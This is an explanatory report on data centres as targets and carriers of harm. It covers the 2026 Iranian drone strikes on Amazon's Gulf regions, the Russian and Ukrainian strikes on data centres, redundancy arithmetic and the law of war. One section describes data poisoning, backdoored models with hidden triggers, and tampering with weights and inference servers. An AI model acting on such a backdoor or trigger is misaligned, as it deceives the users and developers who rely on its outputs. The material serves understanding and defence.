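# Data centres as targets of attack and as carriers of harm

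## What a data centre is made of, and how harm enters and leaves it

A data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Banks, shops and ministries run much of their work on these computers, often renting them from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The largest new sites are used for artificial intelligence. They train models, which means setting a model's internal numbers (its weights) from data, and they run finished models to answer requests, which is called inference. A dependent service is a product or organisation that stops working, or works wrongly, when a data centre or model fails.

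Electricity, heat and data move through a data centre along fixed paths, and most of what can go wrong happens along one of them.

### From the grid to the chip

Power arrives from the grid at high or medium voltage. A substation near the site and transformers at the buildings step it down. The power then goes to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and electronics that carry the load between a loss of grid power and the start of the generators. Distribution units divide the supply among the cooling equipment and the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside the rack, converters lower the voltage again, usually to 48 volts of direct current and then to less than one volt at the chip.

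*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes this path as a cascade in which voltage falls and current rises. Power is voltage times current, so a rack that draws one megawatt at 48 volts needs about 20,000 amperes, which makes the conductors inside the rack extremely hard to design. Manufacturers are therefore moving to 800 volts, where the same megawatt takes 1,250 amperes. However, faults on a direct-current supply are harder to interrupt, so the change requires stricter design of grounding and protection.

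The batteries only power the site until its generators, usually diesel, take over for as long as the fuel lasts. Operators have often sized the generators for the full peak load, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI sites through satellite images and permits, reports in its *Methodology* that backup at the largest sites is increasingly well below the peak. A long grid failure at such a site would presumably stop some of the computing, probably training, since it can pause and resume. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that electricity is worth less than a tenth as much for interruptible work of this kind as for work promised to customers on demand.

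Power problems also cause ordinary outages, and they remain the leading cause of outages with a real impact, according to *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) for the industry adviser Uptime Institute. Repairs can be slow if a large transformer has to be replaced, because average delivery times roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

Harm can pass both ways through the grid connection. When a large site's demand swings, or when many sites disconnect together and then reconnect together, voltage and frequency can shift for everyone else on the grid.

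### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a conventional hall, air handlers blow cool air into the fronts of the servers and draw hot air from the backs. In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps push coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips, and a coolant distribution unit transfers the heat to the building's water loop. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical layout in which one chiller plant, a set of large refrigeration machines, supplies cold water to both the air handlers and the coolant units. Cooling towers or banks of fans release the heat outdoors.

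Shared plant can lead to a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one cause. Two halls with separate servers, coolant units and staff can still overheat together if both depend on the same chillers.

Some sites need few chillers or none. Free cooling uses outside air or outside cold instead, and direct free cooling blows outside air through the servers. Other designs use warm water. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, specifies a water inlet temperature of 45 °C for its current rack. Water that warm can release heat to the open air on almost any day of the year, so fans and radiators can replace chillers.

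A chip's power draw can change in less than a thousandth of a second, but the cooling loop takes far longer to respond. Song and colleagues point out that this lag can limit how hard the chips can run, especially when the software that schedules computing jobs has no information about the cooling controls.

### The control systems

Computers supervise both paths. The building management system monitors and controls cooling, power and fire protection. Many operators also run data centre infrastructure management software, which collects readings from the whole site. In the power path, faster controllers inside the UPS and the converters regulate voltage and trigger the switch to battery power.

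Cao and colleagues write that most industrial sites control cooling reactively. A feedback controller compares the temperature in the hall with a chosen setpoint and turns the cooling up or down. It responds to nothing else, and most management software cannot predict well how changing the setpoint would affect the servers. The arrangement is simple and robust as long as the readings and the setpoint are right. If either is wrong, the controller will hold the hall at the wrong temperature.

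Attackers can therefore use these systems to harm a data centre without explosives. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* lists attacks on cooling and power controls among the methods that leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike would.

### How an AI site differs from an ordinary one

Most data centres use little power per rack. In a spring 2026 survey of more than 800 owners and operators by Donnellan and colleagues, the most common rack drew 4 to 5 kilowatts, and about three quarters of respondents had no rack at 30 kilowatts or above. Help Net Security reports that racks for AI draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts and need liquid cooling above 100. NVIDIA's current model holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The server maker Supermicro's own specification, *DCBBS Blueprints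 for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, provides 227 kilowatts of cooling for each of these racks, about fifty times the power that the most common rack in the survey draws.

Older buildings differ in whether they can take such equipment. The research paper *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says the equipment "may require" new buildings or significant upgrades. Help Net Security's article based on the paper goes further, stating that older sites cannot run it without rebuilding. Not every AI site uses liquid cooling. At New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's own chips, Amazon cools the servers directly with air, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as racks grow denser.

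Training also differs from the work of an ordinary site, which handles many unrelated tasks whose peaks and troughs largely cancel out. Thousands of GPUs perform the same computation on different portions of the data, in lockstep, and exchange results before the next step begins, so their power draw rises and falls together. The swings are steep enough that NVIDIA builds capacitors into its racks to cushion them. Because the GPUs work in lockstep, one failed part can hold up all the others, so training software saves the weights at intervals. An operator can restart the run from the last of these checkpoints and lose only the work done since.

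The size of the largest sites changes from month to month. In late November 2026 Epoch AI put the biggest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the capacity of the computing hardware without cooling and other overheads. New Carlisle was second, at 1,037 megawatts. In October 2025, when New Carlisle had less than half that capacity, Amazon's cloud chief said about 500,000 chips were already running there.

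These figures are estimates of capacity, and a site's average draw is typically 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity, so the computers at Colossus 2 would use roughly 750 to 1,000 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts San Diego's average draw at about 800 megawatts. According to the same page, one estimate in five may be off by more than a factor of 1.4, and the owner of a large site can divide it among many jobs and users instead of using it for a single training run.

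Even with that margin of error, a great deal of computing is now concentrated in a few places. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in total, and by its count the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The sites are also easy to find, because their substations, rows of generators and cooling units stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them.

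### From raw data to an answer

A model begins as a collection of text, code, images or other material that developers gather from the web, buy, or take from their own users. Many developers also start from datasets and models that others have made, which they download from a model hub. Software then filters out duplicates, spam and other material the developer does not want. Training turns what remains into weights, which the developer saves as files and copies to the machines that will run the model. These machines may be in a different data centre or a different country. They perform inference and send the answers to dependent services.

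Harm can enter at every step:

- At collection, someone can place material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. This is data poisoning. Filters catch some of it, but no human being reads a collection of that size.
- During training, a person or program with access to the site can change the code, the data or the settings of the run.
- In storage or on a model hub, an intruder can replace or alter the saved weights.
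- At inference, altered software can change the answers of a model whose weights are perfectly sound.

Malicious changes can spread further when they are made earlier. A tampered inference server affects only the users it serves, while tampered weights affect every machine that loads them. Tampered weights may also affect models that developers derive from the original, either by training it further or by training a new model on its outputs. A large volume of clean training data offers less protection than one might expect, because the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs appears to stay nearly constant as the training set grows.

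### Regions and availability zones

Cloud providers plan for the loss of a building. They group their sites into regions, each covering one area, and divide each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network links, designed to fail separately from the other zones. The zones are close enough together for data to pass between them with very little delay. A bank can therefore keep a live copy of its system in each of two zones, and if a fire stops one copy, the other takes over.

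A copy in a second zone protects only the customers who pay for it, and only against events confined to one zone. The zones of a region share a power grid, a climate and a government, and often the provider's control software. An attacker who can reach one zone may be able to reach another. In March 2026, an Iranian drone attack on Amazon's sites in the Gulf affected several of them and caused outages across the region. A copy in a second region guards against such an event, but it costs more, responds more slowly, and may conflict with laws that keep certain data inside a country.

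A second zone gives less protection to a training run. The processors usually need to sit close together, so if the site is lost, only the last checkpoint survives, provided the operator has stored a copy elsewhere.

### Target and vector, availability and integrity

A data centre is a target when harm is done to it, and a vector when harm reaches others through it. One event can make it both. If a missile hits the building and card payments then fail at a bank whose systems ran inside, the attack has also harmed the bank and its customers. A data centre that is undamaged and working normally can also be a vector, for example by disturbing the power grid, or by training a model on poisoned data and sending its answers to users.

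The kind of loss matters as much as the direction. A loss of availability, meaning that a system can't be used, is obvious at once because pages do not load and requests go unanswered, and operators can begin repairs within minutes. A loss of integrity, meaning that a system's data or outputs have been altered, may show no sign. For example, a model with a backdoor has hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model answers every other request normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. Reading the model's weights is not enough to rule out a backdoor either, because they are billions of numbers with no plain meaning.

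A second copy is the usual remedy for a loss of availability, but it does not protect integrity, because storage systems copy altered weights to the next zone just as they copy good ones. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, will reveal that someone changed the weights after the developer recorded the checksum, but it cannot detect that a model was already poisoned when the developer saved it.

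One kind of loss can also lead to the other. A false temperature reading is a loss of integrity in the control system, and it may cause servers to shut down. The table below therefore gives the main loss in each case.

| Case | Where harm enters or leaves | Role of the data centre | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf | Buildings and equipment | Target, and vector to dependent services | Availability |
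| Strikes on data centres in Kyiv | Buildings and equipment | Target | Availability |
| Strikes on the AI supercomputers of Yandex, the Russian technology company | Buildings and equipment | Target | Availability |
| Failure of cooling, or tampering with it | Cooling plant and its controls | Target | Availability |
| Harmful swings in power draw | Grid connection | Vector | Availability of electricity for others |
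| Poisoning of language models with 250 documents | Collection of training data | Vector | Integrity |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, a model hub | Hub systems and stored models | Target, and vector if a tampered model spreads | Integrity, if someone alters a model |
| Training runs and outputs altered from inside | Training and inference | Target and vector | Integrity |
| Proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI data centres | Any of the paths | Target | Availability, or integrity if the sabotage is covert |

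## Drone strikes on Amazon's cloud regions in the Gulf

In early 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, ran two regions in the Gulf, one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American military bases. On 1 and 2 March its drones disabled parts of both Amazon regions. According to Reuters, cited in The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, this was the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company.

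### How Amazon lost the two regions

The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, when objects "struck the data center, creating sparks and fire" in one of the UAE region's three zones, according to the Amazon notice in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, places the strikes before sunrise. Jarnecki and Sylvia may have mistaken Amazon's times for local ones, since Amazon reports in Pacific time and the first strike came at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific.

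Two more zones failed the next morning. Pingoru's *Alkira incident* (2026), a copy of the log that the networking company Alkira kept for its customers, dates the first errors in Bahrain to about 9 a.m. local time. Amazon announced at 10:46 a.m. UAE time that a second zone in the UAE was down, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). Amazon at first reported only "localized" power issues. It named drones as the cause on the afternoon of 2 March, Pacific time, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). It said drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and in Bahrain one had hit "in close proximity to one of our facilities".

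The Bahrain region kept working for a time because only one of its zones was down. It is less clear when the second one failed. Alkira noticed trouble there on 23 March, and Amazon said around the same time that the conflict had disrupted the region. On 1 April an Iranian attack set fire to a company's site in Bahrain. The interior ministry did not name the company, but *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the strike had damaged Amazon's operations. Amazon dates the loss of the second zone to April, so the trouble in March may have been a temporary interruption.

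Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that by 30 April Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months. Amazon gave the same forecast for Bahrain. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who had carried out the earlier strikes, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles. Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported that nobody could independently verify the claim, and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. A further strike would have changed little for customers because the region had been offline since April.

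On 15 September, Amazon announced that in Bahrain it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in this Region". The same was true of the UAE zone that the first strike had hit, while work continued on the other two UAE zones. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which republishes Amazon's notices, shows no later notice for either region. In March, Amazon had described the third UAE zone as operating normally, but in September it listed that zone as affected without explaining what had happened to it.

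### Damage inside the buildings

After the first strike in the UAE, the fire department shut off both the grid supply and the generators while it fought the fire, presumably because using water near live electrical equipment can be deadly. webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026) calls this a "hard power off", in which the backup systems go down too, so stored generator fuel cannot keep the site running. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

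Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power delivery, and that fire suppression caused "additional water damage". Servers that escaped the blast and fire could still be wet or in a building without working cooling. Restoring electricity alone would not have been enough, because servers without cooling soon overheat and shut down.

Recovery can take a long time even when a drone hits near a data centre rather than the building itself, as Amazon says happened in Bahrain. Amazon first expected the damaged zone there to recover in "many hours". A few hours later it expected "at least a day", because it had to repair the building, the cooling and the power systems, coordinate with the authorities and check that its staff could work safely. By 3 March it had stopped giving an estimate. The forecast of several months followed in April, and in September Amazon promised only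 a further update in early 2027.

### Why the third zone in the UAE was not enough

By 2 March Bahrain had lost one zone and the UAE two, with very different consequences. The Bahrain region worked as its designers intended. Amazon moved most services' traffic away from the damaged zone, and servers already running in the other zones kept running. The main difficulty was with the tools that customers use to start new servers or change their networks, which Amazon had restored for the healthy zones by the next round of notices.

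In the UAE, one of the three zones was still working, but Amazon reported that some services there suffered "due to dependencies on the affected zones". Several of Amazon's services, most importantly the file store S3 and the database DynamoDB, spread their data over a region's zones. Storage of this kind survives the loss of one zone because the others hold enough copies, or enough pieces, to reconstruct every file. If two zones are lost, the remaining one may not hold enough. Databases with three copies also commonly require two of them to agree before accepting a change. This prevents copies that have lost contact with one another from recording contradictory versions, but it also means that a single surviving copy cannot accept changes.

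A customer whose servers were in the healthy zone could therefore find its files unreadable or its database frozen. Other Amazon services, including the one that runs customers' short programs on demand, depend on S3 and DynamoDB and failed with them. Amazon therefore focused on S3 and DynamoDB first, and changed the software so that S3 could operate with fewer zones. By 3 March customers could store new files and read them back. Many older files were still unavailable, and Amazon wrote that full access to them depended on restoring the damaged infrastructure.

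Amazon also limited how many new servers customers could start in the region. Customers who had lost servers in two zones and hoped to rebuild in the third had to compete for the remaining capacity.

### A worked example of redundancy

Patrick Christian, an analyst at the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) that recovery plans relying on a second zone in the same region failed because several sites were lost together. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such plans depend on the assumption that zones fail separately.

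Suppose that a region has three zones, that each has a yearly probability *p* of being lost, and that the losses are independent. There are three ways to lose exactly two zones and one way to lose all three, so the yearly probability of losing two or more is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* = 0.001 this comes to about 0.000003, or one year in 333,000.

Now suppose the danger is a military campaign that has a yearly probability of 0.01 and, if it happens, disables each zone with probability 0.5. During the campaign, the chance of losing two or more zones is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5. The yearly probability of such a loss is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one year in 200, which is about 1,700 times the figure for independent accidents.

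Part of the increase comes from the yearly probability of losing each zone, which has risen from 0.001 to 0.005. The middle row of the table separates this part from the rest.

| Assumption | Yearly probability of losing a given zone | Yearly probability of losing two or more of three |
|---|---|---|
| Rare independent accidents | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| Independent accidents, five times as frequent | 0.005 | 0.000075 |
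| One campaign that threatens all three zones | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Making accidents five times as frequent multiplies the risk by 25. If the accidents also share a common cause, the risk rises by a further factor of 67, although no single zone is in more danger than before.

A fourth zone in the same area would only halve the yearly probability that the campaign destroys every zone, from 0.00125 to 0.000625. A copy in a distant region would help far more. If that region also has a yearly probability of loss of 0.005, but from unrelated causes, the chance of losing both copies in one year is 0.000025, or one in 40,000. Stronger buildings would lower the 0.5 probability that the campaign destroys a given zone, but one campaign could still hit every zone. The UAE is considering underground buildings for a planned AI campus, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access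 at some Mideast data centers*.

The example probably understates the risk to the region under attack, because it assumes that each zone is exposed to attack only once during a campaign. Iran attacked in Bahrain again a month after the first strike.

### Banks, payments and ride-hailing

For most people in the UAE, the attack on Amazon meant that an app would not open. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) lost its mobile app and contact centre for 48 hours. Khan's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026) reported that the bank's branches, cash machines, web banking and corporate platforms kept working, and that the bank said customers' data and accounts had not been compromised. Customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also lost access to some digital services. By 5 March the central bank was saying that banks were operating normally,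 according to The National's *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, central bank says* (2026).

The evidence that Amazon's outage caused the banks' trouble is good but mostly indirect. ADCB blamed a regional IT disruption without naming Amazon. The timing fits, and Reuters cited a person familiar with the situation as saying the AWS outages had affected some banking operations.

Smaller companies were more open. Alaan, which provides company payment cards, told its customers that an AWS outage had taken down its app and web dashboard. Employees could not submit receipts, but their cards still worked and money still reached their accounts. The chief executive of the insurance website Policybazaar UAE said in Business Recorder's *India’s Policybazaar UAE unit expects full recovery within 48 hours* (2026) that the company's entire operation "went bust" for a couple of days because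 all of it ran on AWS. On 6 March it was 60 to 70 per cent restored.

Careem, which many UAE residents use to order taxis and food, also went down. Christian writes that this disrupted daily life for millions of people.

The same strikes halted one company's entire business, while another lost only its receipts. The effect depended on which functions each company had placed in the region and whether its functions could run without one another. Outsiders can rarely tell this in advance. Jarnecki and Sylvia write that most governments don't know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud sites.

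### Who recovered, and who could not move

The customers who recovered fastest already had a working copy elsewhere. On 2 March the data company Snowflake advised customers who replicated their data to switch to the other copy (*AWS*, 2026). The news site EnterpriseAM had only a backup and was down for more than a day before it could run from it, according to its report *Dubai’s data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem*.

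From early March Amazon urged customers of its Bahrain region to copy their data elsewhere while the remaining zones still worked, and it says that most did so before the second zone failed. On 2 April, after that failure, the software company Kong declared an indefinite outage of its Middle East service and told customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). The database company MongoDB warned that customers could neither move their Bahrain databases nor restore them from backups there, and that data held only in Bahrain had no recovery option (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

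Some customers could not follow Amazon's advice, because the law required them to keep their data in the country. Banks, hospitals and government agencies are often subject to such data-residency rules. Amazon had only one region in the UAE and one in Bahrain, so using a second Amazon region meant moving data abroad. Christian writes that these customers had to wait for the outage to end because they could not legally move to a working region.

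By 10 March the UAE's central bank had issued short-term "no-objection certificates" that let banks move some data to foreign data centres, as Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported. The central bank named no preferred countries and decided case by case, according to Unlock Blockchain. ADCB's app was back by 4 March, so the permission may have mattered less for that first recovery than as protection against another strike. Two bank executives told Unlock Blockchain that institutions had asked for it as a precaution, even where their systems were unharmed. Semafor found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf.

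Governments use data residency rules to keep data under their own courts and regulators and to make it harder for a foreign government to seize it or cut off access. But Jarnecki and Sylvia regard the strikes as a challenge to the argument that keeping data at home makes a country more secure. They note that Ukraine expanded its digital public services under Russian bombardment with the help of cloud sites abroad. However, they also caution that if Iran is choosing sites because American companies own them, moving to another American-owned site abroad may not take a customer out of danger.

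### Data that Amazon could not restore

Some of Amazon's customers permanently lost access to their data. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* treats both September notices as an admission of permanent loss, though Amazon's wording is firmer for Bahrain. Amazon wrote that it had "exhausted every option" for restoring what customers there had not moved in time, but for the UAE zone it wrote only that it was unable to restore access. It did not say how many customers were affected or how much data was involved, so the scale of the loss is unknown.

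In the UAE, the loss covers data that was stored only in one zone, and customers with a copy in either of the other zones may still recover it. In Bahrain, keeping a copy in a second zone did not protect the data. Amazon wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". Those include services that automatically keep copies in several zones, so customers who had followed the usual advice on redundancy, but only within Bahrain, could lose everything they had not moved.

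In March 2021, five years before the strikes, an accidental fire destroyed one of the French provider OVHcloud's data centres in Strasbourg and damaged a neighbouring one. Some customers lost both their data and their backups because they were stored at the same site. In Bahrain, the distance between zones would probably have saved the data from a fire, but it did not protect against an attacker who could strike more than one zone.

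### Iran's stated reasons and the military use of the sites

Iran gave different reasons at different times. Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that in March the Fars news agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. On 2 April the Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle, another American cloud provider, in Dubai. They described this as a response to the killing of Iranians and spoke of "disabling the terror machine", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* quotes a related statement in which the Guards called their targets "American intelligence companies". In July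 the Guards presented their claimed missile attack as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant.

Jarnecki and Sylvia consider it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE sites, because its strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. They suggest three possible motives, which could have operated together: to scare off the foreign investment on which the Gulf states have staked much of their economic future, to disrupt military computing or learn something about it, and to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war when their banking apps stopped working.

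It is well established that the American military uses Amazon's cloud in general. Amazon is one of four companies in the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract. Jarnecki and Sylvia write that Amazon hosts the Maven Smart System, a military platform built by the software company Palantir, and that Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military. Kahn reports that the American military runs Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence functions, and that several news organisations say the military used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* gives a narrower account, in which the military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS and possibly other systems.

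None of this shows that the buildings Iran hit were used for military work. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and the American military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. A contract with a cloud provider is weak evidence of where the work is done, because the provider can run it in any of dozens of regions. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites held anything of military value, so they read the attack mainly as a message to those who support American forces.

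### The law of war and buildings with two uses

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Iran and the United States have signed but never ratified it, though lawyers widely regard its central rules on targeting as customary law that binds every state. These rules permit attacks only on military objectives. To count as a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

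A data centre that serves only banks and shops is not a military objective under this test, while one that an army runs for itself normally would be. A commercial site can become a military objective if an army also uses it. Its civilian customers then have to rely on the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Jarnecki and Sylvia state the rule more strictly than the treaty does, saying that the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm.

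The case for Iran starts from the American decision to run military work on commercial servers. If a system that helps to choose targets runs in a building, the building contributes to military action, even if a bank uses the next rack. Otherwise an army could protect its computers by renting space among civilians. The treaty also requires states to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, and a shared cloud puts them together. A defender of the strikes could add that the harms that count under the treaty are deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so two days without a banking app may weigh little.

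The case against the strikes is stronger on the known facts. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military before striking it, and must treat a normally civilian object as civilian if in doubt. By Fars's account, the strikes were meant to discover what the sites were used for, which the attacker should have verified first. The permanent loss of customers' data and the destruction of civilian servers are also more serious harms than an app being unavailable. Jarnecki and Sylvia argue that even if the sites did host American or Israeli military work, that would not necessarily have justified the harm to civilians.

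The Guards' later talk of retaliation does not help Iran's legal case either. Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so the killing of Iranians would not make a civilian data centre a lawful target. Iran would not need to claim retaliation to justify targeting a data centre that was a military objective.

Much of the disagreement is about how easily cloud computing can move. If the military can shift its work to another region within minutes, destroying one building gains the attacker almost nothing, and the strike fails the test of definite military advantage. But the events in the UAE show that moving is not always easy, and even a short interruption might matter during a battle. The military advantage depends on whether the military customer kept a working copy elsewhere, which an attacker is unlikely to know. The strikes on Yandex's AI supercomputers in Russia raise the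 same question of military use.

Cloud providers do not publish who their clients are or where each client's work runs. A bank in Abu Dhabi therefore has no better way than Iran to find out whether its work runs in the same building as an army's.

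## Strikes on data centres in Kyiv and on Yandex's AI supercomputers

On 23 September 2026 a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre that housed the equipment of MiroHost, a Ukrainian company that hosts websites and registers internet addresses. The company's staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in Scientific American that the loss affected only about one MiroHost customer in twenty.

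Two weeks later Ukraine began striking data centres in Russia. The first three it hit belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine as well as taxis, food delivery, payments and a cloud service. Two of them also held the supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models.

### How MiroHost kept most of its customers online

Stokel-Walker credits MiroHost's preparation in reserving enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian equipment. Olshansky says this in effect doubled the company's capacity, so MiroHost was paying for about two computers for each one it needed.

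According to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Росія знищила ще один датацентр у Києві*, Olshansky told a Ukrainian news site that about 95 per cent of MiroHost's customers work outside Ukraine and that their services continued as normal. Delo.ua's *Росія знищила український дата-центр із потужностями MiroHost* cites the same interview but gives the share as 90 per cent. That would leave one customer in ten in Ukraine, and perhaps half of those switched to a reserve copy. On either figure, if Olshansky meant that the customers abroad already had their websites on foreign servers, most customers kept their services because nothing of theirs was in the building.

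Other companies in Kyiv fared worse. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) reports that an attack on the same day damaged a data centre containing network equipment of the internet provider UTELS and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Cityhost, another hosting company, lost part of its equipment and began restoring customers' backups on servers abroad, which is slower than switching to a running copy.

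On 25 September a drone hit an office building that housed a data centre of the internet provider Datagroup. The attack killed four people in the area, according to BBC reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites and started repairs. Ballistic missiles destroyed the data centre on 18–19 October, and the company said it could not restore the site. Mediasat's *Russian ballistic missiles destroy Datagroup’s Kyiv data center* (2026) notes that Datagroup did not disclose how many customers used the site or whether the move to backups caused outages. A strike on 26 September forced Cosmonova to shut down its data centre, which interrupted the broadcasts of several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*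 (2026).

Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup site. Ukraine's foreign minister replied that such sites are civilian and carry alerts warning people of missiles and drones. The same legal test applies here as to the strikes in the Gulf, and in both cases the public evidence about military use is limited.

### What stopped at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir

Ukrainian drones reached the Yandex site at Sasovo, about 300 kilometres from Moscow, in the early hours of 8 October. Yandex's cloud service recorded the first disruption at about 1:31 a.m., according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. A fire broke out and the whole data centre stopped working. The data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, so at first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant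 to hit the plant or the data centre. Strikes on two more Yandex sites over the next three days make it unlikely that the data centre was hit by accident.

Sources disagree on the dates and order of the strikes. The New Indian Express's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* dates the Kaluga strike to 9 October and the Vladimir strike to 11 October. UA.News's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* puts Kaluga before Sasovo and dates the Vladimir strike to the night of 10 October. Sasovo must have been hit first, because Interfax's *"Яндекс" устраняет последствия инцидента в дата-центре в Сасово* carried Yandex's statement about it on 8 October, a day before the company reported any damage at Kaluga. The two dates for Vladimir may both refer to the night of 10–11 October.

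At Kaluga the drones disabled several of the self-contained modules that make up the site, but Yandex did not report a complete stop. The Vladimir site stopped completely. The Insider gives the Kaluga site's design capacity as 63 megawatts, with room for more than 3,800 racks. That is large for Russia but only about a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

Yandex's services got worse with each strike. After the Sasovo strike, the company said that its main services were working normally and advised cloud customers to move to its other availability zones. But the outage limited customers' ability to create the new virtual machines and databases they needed to move. Amazon's customers in the UAE had the same problem in March. By the time drones had hit all three sites, traffic was at 30 per cent of its usual level on Yandex's cloud network and 63 per cent on its main network,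 according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks reported in Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Yandex bot traffic nearly eliminated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*.

This fits what a person familiar with Yandex's systems told the Russian news outlet The Bell, that the company could lose one site without critical consequences, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. The New Indian Express reports that Yandex had held drills for the loss of one data centre. It had also actually lost one on 30 March 2025, when an accident at a substation cut both power lines to the site and several services failed, including the cloud. That outage was brief, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА атаковали ЦОД «Яндекса»* (2026). In October 2026 there was a fire, and two more sites were hit before Yandex could recover.

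Ukraine later hit a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and another that serves VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. The table lists the strikes from that autumn whose sites are named in these reports.

| Date in 2026 | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | MiroHost's site, Kyiv | Destroyed |
| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged; services ran from backup sites |
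| 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shut down; television broadcasts interrupted |
| Early October | Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Shut down |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; complete stop |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete stop |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | No effect on operations, according to the bank |
| 18 October | VKontakte's site, St Petersburg | Extent undisclosed |
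| 18–19 October | Datagroup, Kyiv | Destroyed |

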